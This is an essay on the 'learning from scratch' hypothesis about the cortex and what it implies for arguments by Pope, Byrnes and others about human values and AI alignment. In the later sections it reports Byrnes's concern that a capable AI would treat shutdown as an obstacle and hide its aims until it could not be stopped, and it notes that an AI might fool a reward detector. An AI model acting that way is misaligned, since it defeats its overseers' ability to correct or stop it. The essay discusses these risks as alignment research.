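Autism is the least clear of these cases because it has many genetic causes and researchers disagree about the mechanism. Autistic people differ widely, but common features include repetitive behaviour and difficulty with social communication. Some nativists attribute the social difficulties to damage in an innate "theory-of-mind" module for working out what others think. On a learning-from-scratch account, a child might instead find company less rewarding, pay less attention to people and so learn less about them. Unusual senses or learning parameters could have similar effects.

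Some research on mice supports a role for reward. *Social stress and affiliative touch*, a 2026 review, cites experiments in which mice became less sociable after researchers reduced the activity of autism-related genes early in life in the nucleus accumbens and in a midbrain area that produces dopamine. *Functional disruption of oxytocin projections participates atypical social and anxiety-like behaviours* (2025) reports that an inbred strain used as a model of autism has fewer neurons in the hypothalamus that make oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour. A smaller share of those neurons also respond when the animal meets another mouse. But a mouse may avoid company for many reasons, so these results are weak evidence about autistic people.

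An extra copy of the Williams region also raises the chance of autism. *Gtf2i-encoded transcription factor Tfii-i regulates myelination via Sox10 and Mbp regulatory elements* (2025) links the duplication to delayed speech and autism-related behaviour. Martin and colleagues found that mice with an extra copy of *Gtf2i* were no less social than others, and people with the duplication share the anxiety and intellectual disability common in Williams syndrome. These findings count against a simple account in which too little GTF2I makes people sociable and too much makes them withdrawn. In *Understanding Autism From a Cross-Syndrome Developmental Perspective*, Karmiloff-Smith (2011) also argued that autism and Williams syndrome have much in common as they develop.

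If a mutation impaired only children's reasoning about other people's beliefs, and their senses, general learning and interest in people had been normal since infancy, the impairment would be hard to explain without innate social content. Researchers would have to follow carriers from birth to confirm that these had been normal, because by school age the same difficulty could result from years of paying less attention to people.

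## What follows for arguments about human and AI values if the hypothesis fails

The learning-from-scratch hypothesis could be wrong about a small patch of cortex or about most of it, but the consequences for theories of values also depend on what is inborn. These theories would change a great deal if newborns had a concept of a person, and almost not at all if they only had an edge detector in the visual cortex. Two of the arguments at stake are about people. One is that genes can't point at learned concepts, and the other is that simple rewards are enough for human values to grow. The other two arguments are about AI. Pope argues that developers should compare AI training with a human lifetime and not with evolution, and Byrnes wants to give future AI systems the kind of rewards that make people care about one another.

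### Evolution or a lifetime

People who worry about AI often point to evolution as a warning. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, but people don't try to pass on as many as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, concludes that training an AI on an exact objective doesn't necessarily produce an AI that pursues it.

In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), Pope argues that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through the brain's learning process and reward circuits. Each person's values grew from these and from the person's surroundings. If researchers knew all three, they would learn nothing more about that person's values from evolution. Pope also argues that AI training is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution, because training adjusts the network itself, whereas evolution adjusts a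 much smaller genome.

Pope adds that humans evolved only once, while billions of people have each learned their values under slightly different conditions, and researchers can study them today. He also thinks evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no concept of it. None of them could come to value it, so there was no variation in that trait for selection to act on. In predicting how an AI's goals will relate to its training, he gave evidence from human lifetimes about 60% of the weight, evolution 4%, and everything else, including current AI research, 36%. He later moved much of the weight to AI research.

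The choice of comparison matters because human lifetimes look more reassuring than evolution. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not wipe them out after becoming very powerful. Pope doesn't conclude that alignment is easy, because people don't pursue the reward that trained them either. For example, most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a relative.

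Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) extends the argument to sudden jumps in ability. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Without culture, what each generation learns is lost when it dies. If culture saves even one part in 10,000, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Pope thinks this explains humanity's sudden rise. AI developers can't get a similar speedup, because they already use most of their computing power for one large training run rather than for millions of small ones whose results they discard.

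This argument assumes that each brain is "initialized from scratch". On that assumption, ancient and modern humans are separate training runs in different environments, rather than one system trained in the ancestral world and then moved to the modern one.

### Copying social instincts

Byrnes expects a brain-like AI's code to include a reward function that programmers can write however they like. With the wrong one, the AI would not care whether people lived or died. In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), he writes that human social instincts seem to be proof that some reward functions produce agents that are not ruthless. He wants researchers to find the principle behind those instincts and apply it to AI.

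In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes rates research on reward functions four out of five stars as a priority, or five if it focuses on alignment. He complains that researchers have studied how to maximize a reward much more than which reward to choose. The few existing ideas include rewarding curiosity and inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. He hopes this research will complement efforts to understand how human social instincts work.

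### Four ways to be wrong

The table lists four ways in which the hypothesis could fail and what each would do to the four arguments.

| What turns out to be inborn | Genes can't point at learned concepts | Simple rewards are enough for human values | Engineers can copy the rewards behind social instincts | A lifetime is the right comparison for AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the early sensory cortex | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
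| Behaviours in the amygdala or striatum | Holds | Weaker | Holds, but harder to carry out | Holds |
| Concepts in the association cortex, such as "person" or "cheater" | Fails for those concepts | Fails for values that depend on them | Fails unless engineers also supply the concepts | Weaker |
| A general head start ("evolutionary pretraining") | Depends on where concepts form | Weaker | Uncertain | Much weaker |

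Inborn edge detectors would contradict shard theory's first assumption, that the cortex starts with random local wiring, but the rest of the theory doesn't depend on edges. Turner already allows genes to use signals from the retina, and signals from edge detectors are no more closely related to the idea of death. Engineers would not need to copy the detectors, since artificial networks quickly learn their own.

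Innate behaviours in the amygdala or striatum would matter more. A mouse that avoids fox odour is responding to a smell, so Turner's argument would be unaffected. But each such behaviour adds to what genes supply, making it harder to argue that a few crude rewards are enough. Pope had already moved some way in this direction by 2023, when he talked to the AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan. He accepted Byrnes's explanation of why salt-deprived rats approach a stick they had learned to avoid, and mentioned that babies tend to look at faces. That tendency affects what babies learn about, and so what they come to value, even though it isn't a reward.

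The practical difficulty for Byrnes would be that researchers who mapped only the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss some of the circuits they were looking for. If cells in those circuits started with a useful response and then changed with experience, researchers could not tell from an adult brain which part of the response was inborn. Engineers might then copy the effects of one animal's experience along with the instinct.

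### Inborn concepts

Innate concepts in the association cortex, the areas that combine information from several senses, would most weaken the arguments about people. If every newborn had neurons for "person" in a predictable place, genes could connect them to a reward. Turner's argument would then fail for that concept, though it would still hold for money and marriage. Engineers would also have a method for connecting a concept to a reward that they could copy.

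AI developers could train a network to recognize people, freeze it, and reward an AI whenever the network detected a happy person. But a capable AI might find it easier to fool the detector than to make anyone happy. If the hypothesis fails, humans would be evidence that an inborn concept can support lasting concern for others, but not that just any detector can.

Shard theory would lose its main evidence. Simple rewards might still be enough to produce something like human values, but people would no longer be an example of this, because they would have started with more than simple rewards and a learning algorithm. How much this mattered would depend on which concepts were inborn, since an inborn detector for cheats, for example, might explain indignation but not love.

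Byrnes's plan would also be incomplete. Suppose the hypothalamus contains a rule that makes another person's distress unpleasant, and the rule gets its information about people from an inborn concept in the cortex. If engineers copied the rule into a network with random weights, the rule would have no input. They would have to supply the concept or find a way for the network to learn it and connect it to the rule.

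Pope could repair the comparison by adding inborn concepts to the list of things that determine a person's values. But an AI that started from random weights would lack those concepts, so a human lifetime would be a less accurate guide to its training.

### A general head start

Under "evolutionary pretraining", the cortex might start with weights that make it moderately good at many things, without any neuron representing a particular concept. Genes still could not specify where a concept is located unless those starting weights made it form in the same place in everyone's cortex.

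The same rewards can produce different values in learners that start differently. For example, two networks might receive a reward whenever someone smiles at them. If one already treats a face as part of a person and the other treats it as just another picture, the first could come to value happy people and the second images of smiles. If human brains start out more like the first network, copying human rewards into an AI that doesn't could give it the wrong values. Training the AI first on a large amount of human text or video might make up for the difference, but engineers could not be sure that it would have the same effect.

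This kind of failure is the most serious for Pope. Evolution would then resemble the long first stage of an AI's training, and a lifetime would resemble the shorter adjustment that follows. Modern people would also carry content that evolution had fitted to the ancestral world, so they would partly be systems trained in one environment and acting in another, which is the comparison Yudkowsky's side needs. Some of Pope's reasons would be unaffected, including the number of people available to study and the fact that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness.

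The size of the genome limits how much innate knowledge it can encode. Marblestone told Patel that evolution may have stored most of its knowledge in reward functions, which take little space. Patel compared them to a thousand lines of code, each specifying one reward. This is plausible, though the experiments on compressed networks show that a small genome can also store some useful weights.

### If the hypothesis holds

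If the cortex does learn from scratch, developers of a brain-like AI face the problem of making a system value something it may not yet have a concept of. Evolution somehow solved this problem, and Turner illustrated it with an AI meant to value trees. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes imagines programmers who want an AI to cure Alzheimer's disease, and points out that the AI may not have that concept early in training.

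Ilya Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that it was "really mysterious how evolution encodes high-level desires". A liking for certain smells is easy to explain, because genes can connect the cells that detect a chemical to dopamine neurons. A desire for a good reputation is harder to explain, because no sense organ detects reputation and a large part of the brain has to work it out from many pieces of information. He was also struck by how recently such desires seem to have evolved and by how reliable they are, since even people with serious mental or emotional problems tend to care what others think of them.

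Patel suggested that this might be a success story for alignment. The brainstem could contain a drive to find a successful partner without representing what success means, and the cortex could work out what it means in the modern world. But this account describes the result more than the mechanism.

Marblestone thinks Byrnes's Thought Assessors supply the mechanism. They might also explain how social desires evolved so quickly, which puzzled Sutskever, since a new social desire would require a small change to the Steering Subsystem and no new concept in the cortex.

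Pope described a related possibility to Filan. People are often angry when they are hungry or in pain, so an innate circuit could respond to brain activity that accompanies both states, which would be more closely related to anger than to most other things. The circuit might also detect broad patterns of activity, since scalp recordings can identify emotions better than chance without measuring single neurons. Genes could then make feelings such as awe more rewarding for some people, who might become more religious as a result. Nobody has found such a circuit, but the idea shows that genes could influence how people feel about a concept without fixing its location in the brain.

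### The hopeful reading

Turner and Pope find the hypothesis encouraging because it suggests that people come to care about one another without anything needing to locate their concepts. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner infers that the inborn machinery is relatively simple, just as the code for training a network is much simpler than the trained network. Engineers might be able to build something similar.

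Pope told Filan that the best way to align an AI is to make it form values, as far as possible, by the same process as people do. He compared this to copying a painting. A camera records the colours more accurately than a human copyist, but the copyist also reproduces the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint, without having to think of measuring them. Nobody has a complete list of what people value, so repeating the process might preserve things that a list would leave out. The alternative is a method that could align an AI with any goal its makers chose, but Pope doubted that such a method exists.

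This is a good reason to study how values form, but engineers still wouldn't know which parts of the process they can omit. A child has a body, depends on adults for years and grows up among others of roughly equal power. Some people become cruel, so repeating the process would also repeat its failures. A commenter on Pope's 2022 essay objected that many people value doing what is right, but philosophers disagree about what that means, and it is unclear how an AI would learn to value the correct version.

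### The worried reading

Byrnes draws nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same picture of the brain. If learning is general and the reward function supplies the motives, an AI with a different reward function will have different motives, even if it is raised like a human. Marblestone, summarizing Byrnes's concern, says an AI probably needs far fewer innate drives to be highly capable than to be kind. Some curiosity might be enough to make it highly capable.

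Byrnes thinks a good childhood would not solve the problem. Programmers could choose the AI's early surroundings, but it would keep learning after it left them. Like adults who drop their parents' habits after moving to a distant city, it would settle into whatever suited its reward function in the real world.

Researchers today can correct a bad reward function by training an agent, watching what it does, switching it off if they don't like the result, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time and then fail suddenly. He expects an AI that plans well enough and cares about the distant future to treat being switched off as an obstacle, and it may hide its aims until nobody can stop it. He doubts that developers will avoid building such AIs, because such AIs will get more done.

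He also doesn't think developers can rely on reading the AI's concepts directly. They might understand one entry in its world model, but the model would have millions, and they would change as the AI learned. A company that kept pausing its AI to inspect it would fall behind a less careful competitor.

A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* doubted that any reward function could be safe by itself, because a very capable system that maximizes a single number hard enough tends towards extreme solutions. Designers would also need to control its early training, its surroundings and its constraints. Byrnes can answer that people learn from rewards and are mostly not ruthless, but this is weaker evidence than he needs because nobody has tested human instincts in an agent much more powerful than everyone around it.

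Pope and Byrnes therefore disagree mainly about how much the details of the reward function matter. If a few simple rewards produce kindness in almost any human-like learner, Pope's optimism is reasonable. If kindness depends on dozens of specific circuits, a developer who leaves them out will probably not get kindness by luck. Both accept that the cortex learns from scratch, so evidence for that can't settle the disagreement, but evidence about what the hypothalamus and brainstem contain could.

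### Mapping the Steering Subsystem

To collect that evidence on a large scale, Marblestone proposes mapping every connection in a mouse brain, in a human Steering Subsystem, and in the brains of several mammals with different social instincts. Researchers could then compare the circuits of, say, a mouse, a shrew and a small primate, and see which differences go with which instincts. Patel objected that a complete wiring diagram might explain little, since researchers can see every weight of a language model and still struggle to say why it is intelligent. Marblestone answered that he wants to know the cortex's learning rule, its architecture and the signals that train it, and doesn't need to know how it represents the Golden Gate Bridge.

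The plan makes the most sense if the hypothesis is roughly right. Byrnes's Steering Subsystem is less than a tenth of the human brain, so researchers could leave most of the cortex unmapped. If important social concepts were inborn in the association cortex, researchers would have to map much more of the brain.

According to Marblestone, a report for the Wellcome Trust put the cost of the first complete map of a mouse brain at several billion dollars. E11 Bio, a research organization he supports, is trying to reduce this to the low tens of millions. A human brain is about a thousand times larger, so a complete human map would still cost billions. He thinks a concentrated effort costing hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars could make real progress within about ten years.

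The maps may come too late. Marblestone concedes that they would hardly matter if AI transformed the world within a few years. In his essay for Asterisk, he also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not show how to steer a superintelligence.

### Language models

Developers set a language model's initial weights at random, so we know the model starts from scratch even if the hypothesis about the cortex fails in any of the four ways. Such a failure would affect only whether people are a good guide to what the model will become.

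Language models also avoid the hardest part of the genome's problem. They acquire concepts such as honesty and kindness by learning to predict text, before developers reward them for anything. Developers can then refer to these concepts with examples or plain instructions, whereas genes have to set up their circuits before the concepts exist. In one method Pope described to Filan, researchers label passages of the training text as good or bad, and the model learns what goes with each label. The researchers can later ask it for good text without having to find the neurons that represent goodness.

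Having human concepts doesn't make a language model aligned, because a model can understand kindness without acting kindly. But it does make the inaccessibility argument much less relevant to language models than to brains. Pope still thinks the two are closely similar, because both learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reward to direct the result. If he is right, studying human lifetimes could still help developers predict how reward will change a model that already has human concepts.

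Byrnes sees much less resemblance. He argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which is why they follow instructions fairly sensibly. People don't learn this way, because hearing a word does not automatically make a child say it. He believes the same imitation prevents language models from working things out far beyond what humans already know, so he expects developers to return to agents that learn mainly from reward and to lose this advantage. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as on a continuous path to superintelligence. He expects a different, brain-like design to reach superintelligence, perhaps in 5 to 25 years.

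*We need a field of Reward Function Design* lists Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and David Silver among the prominent researchers who, like him, expect a return to reward-driven agents. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) quotes LeCun's prediction that larger language models alone will not reach human-level AI, and Sutskever's view that the field needs new research again.

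Part of Byrnes's case has become harder to defend in 2026. AI models have proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, and they often complete programming projects that would take a skilled person more than a day. The idea that they can't go beyond what people have already worked out is no longer plausible. In January 2026, Byrnes set a different test, in which an AI must found a company and build it up over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. Proving a conjecture doesn't meet that test, which requires an AI to keep learning from its own experience for years. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he argues that imitation can't provide this ability, but leaves open whether developers could add it to a language model by other means.

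Marblestone writes in Asterisk that if language models turn out to be enough, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. That is true of the parts about brain-like designs, but the worry about rewards may still apply, because developers already use rewards to train language models after the imitation stage. As more of a model's ability comes from this later training, its makers can rely less on imitation to keep its behaviour human, and what they reward matters more.
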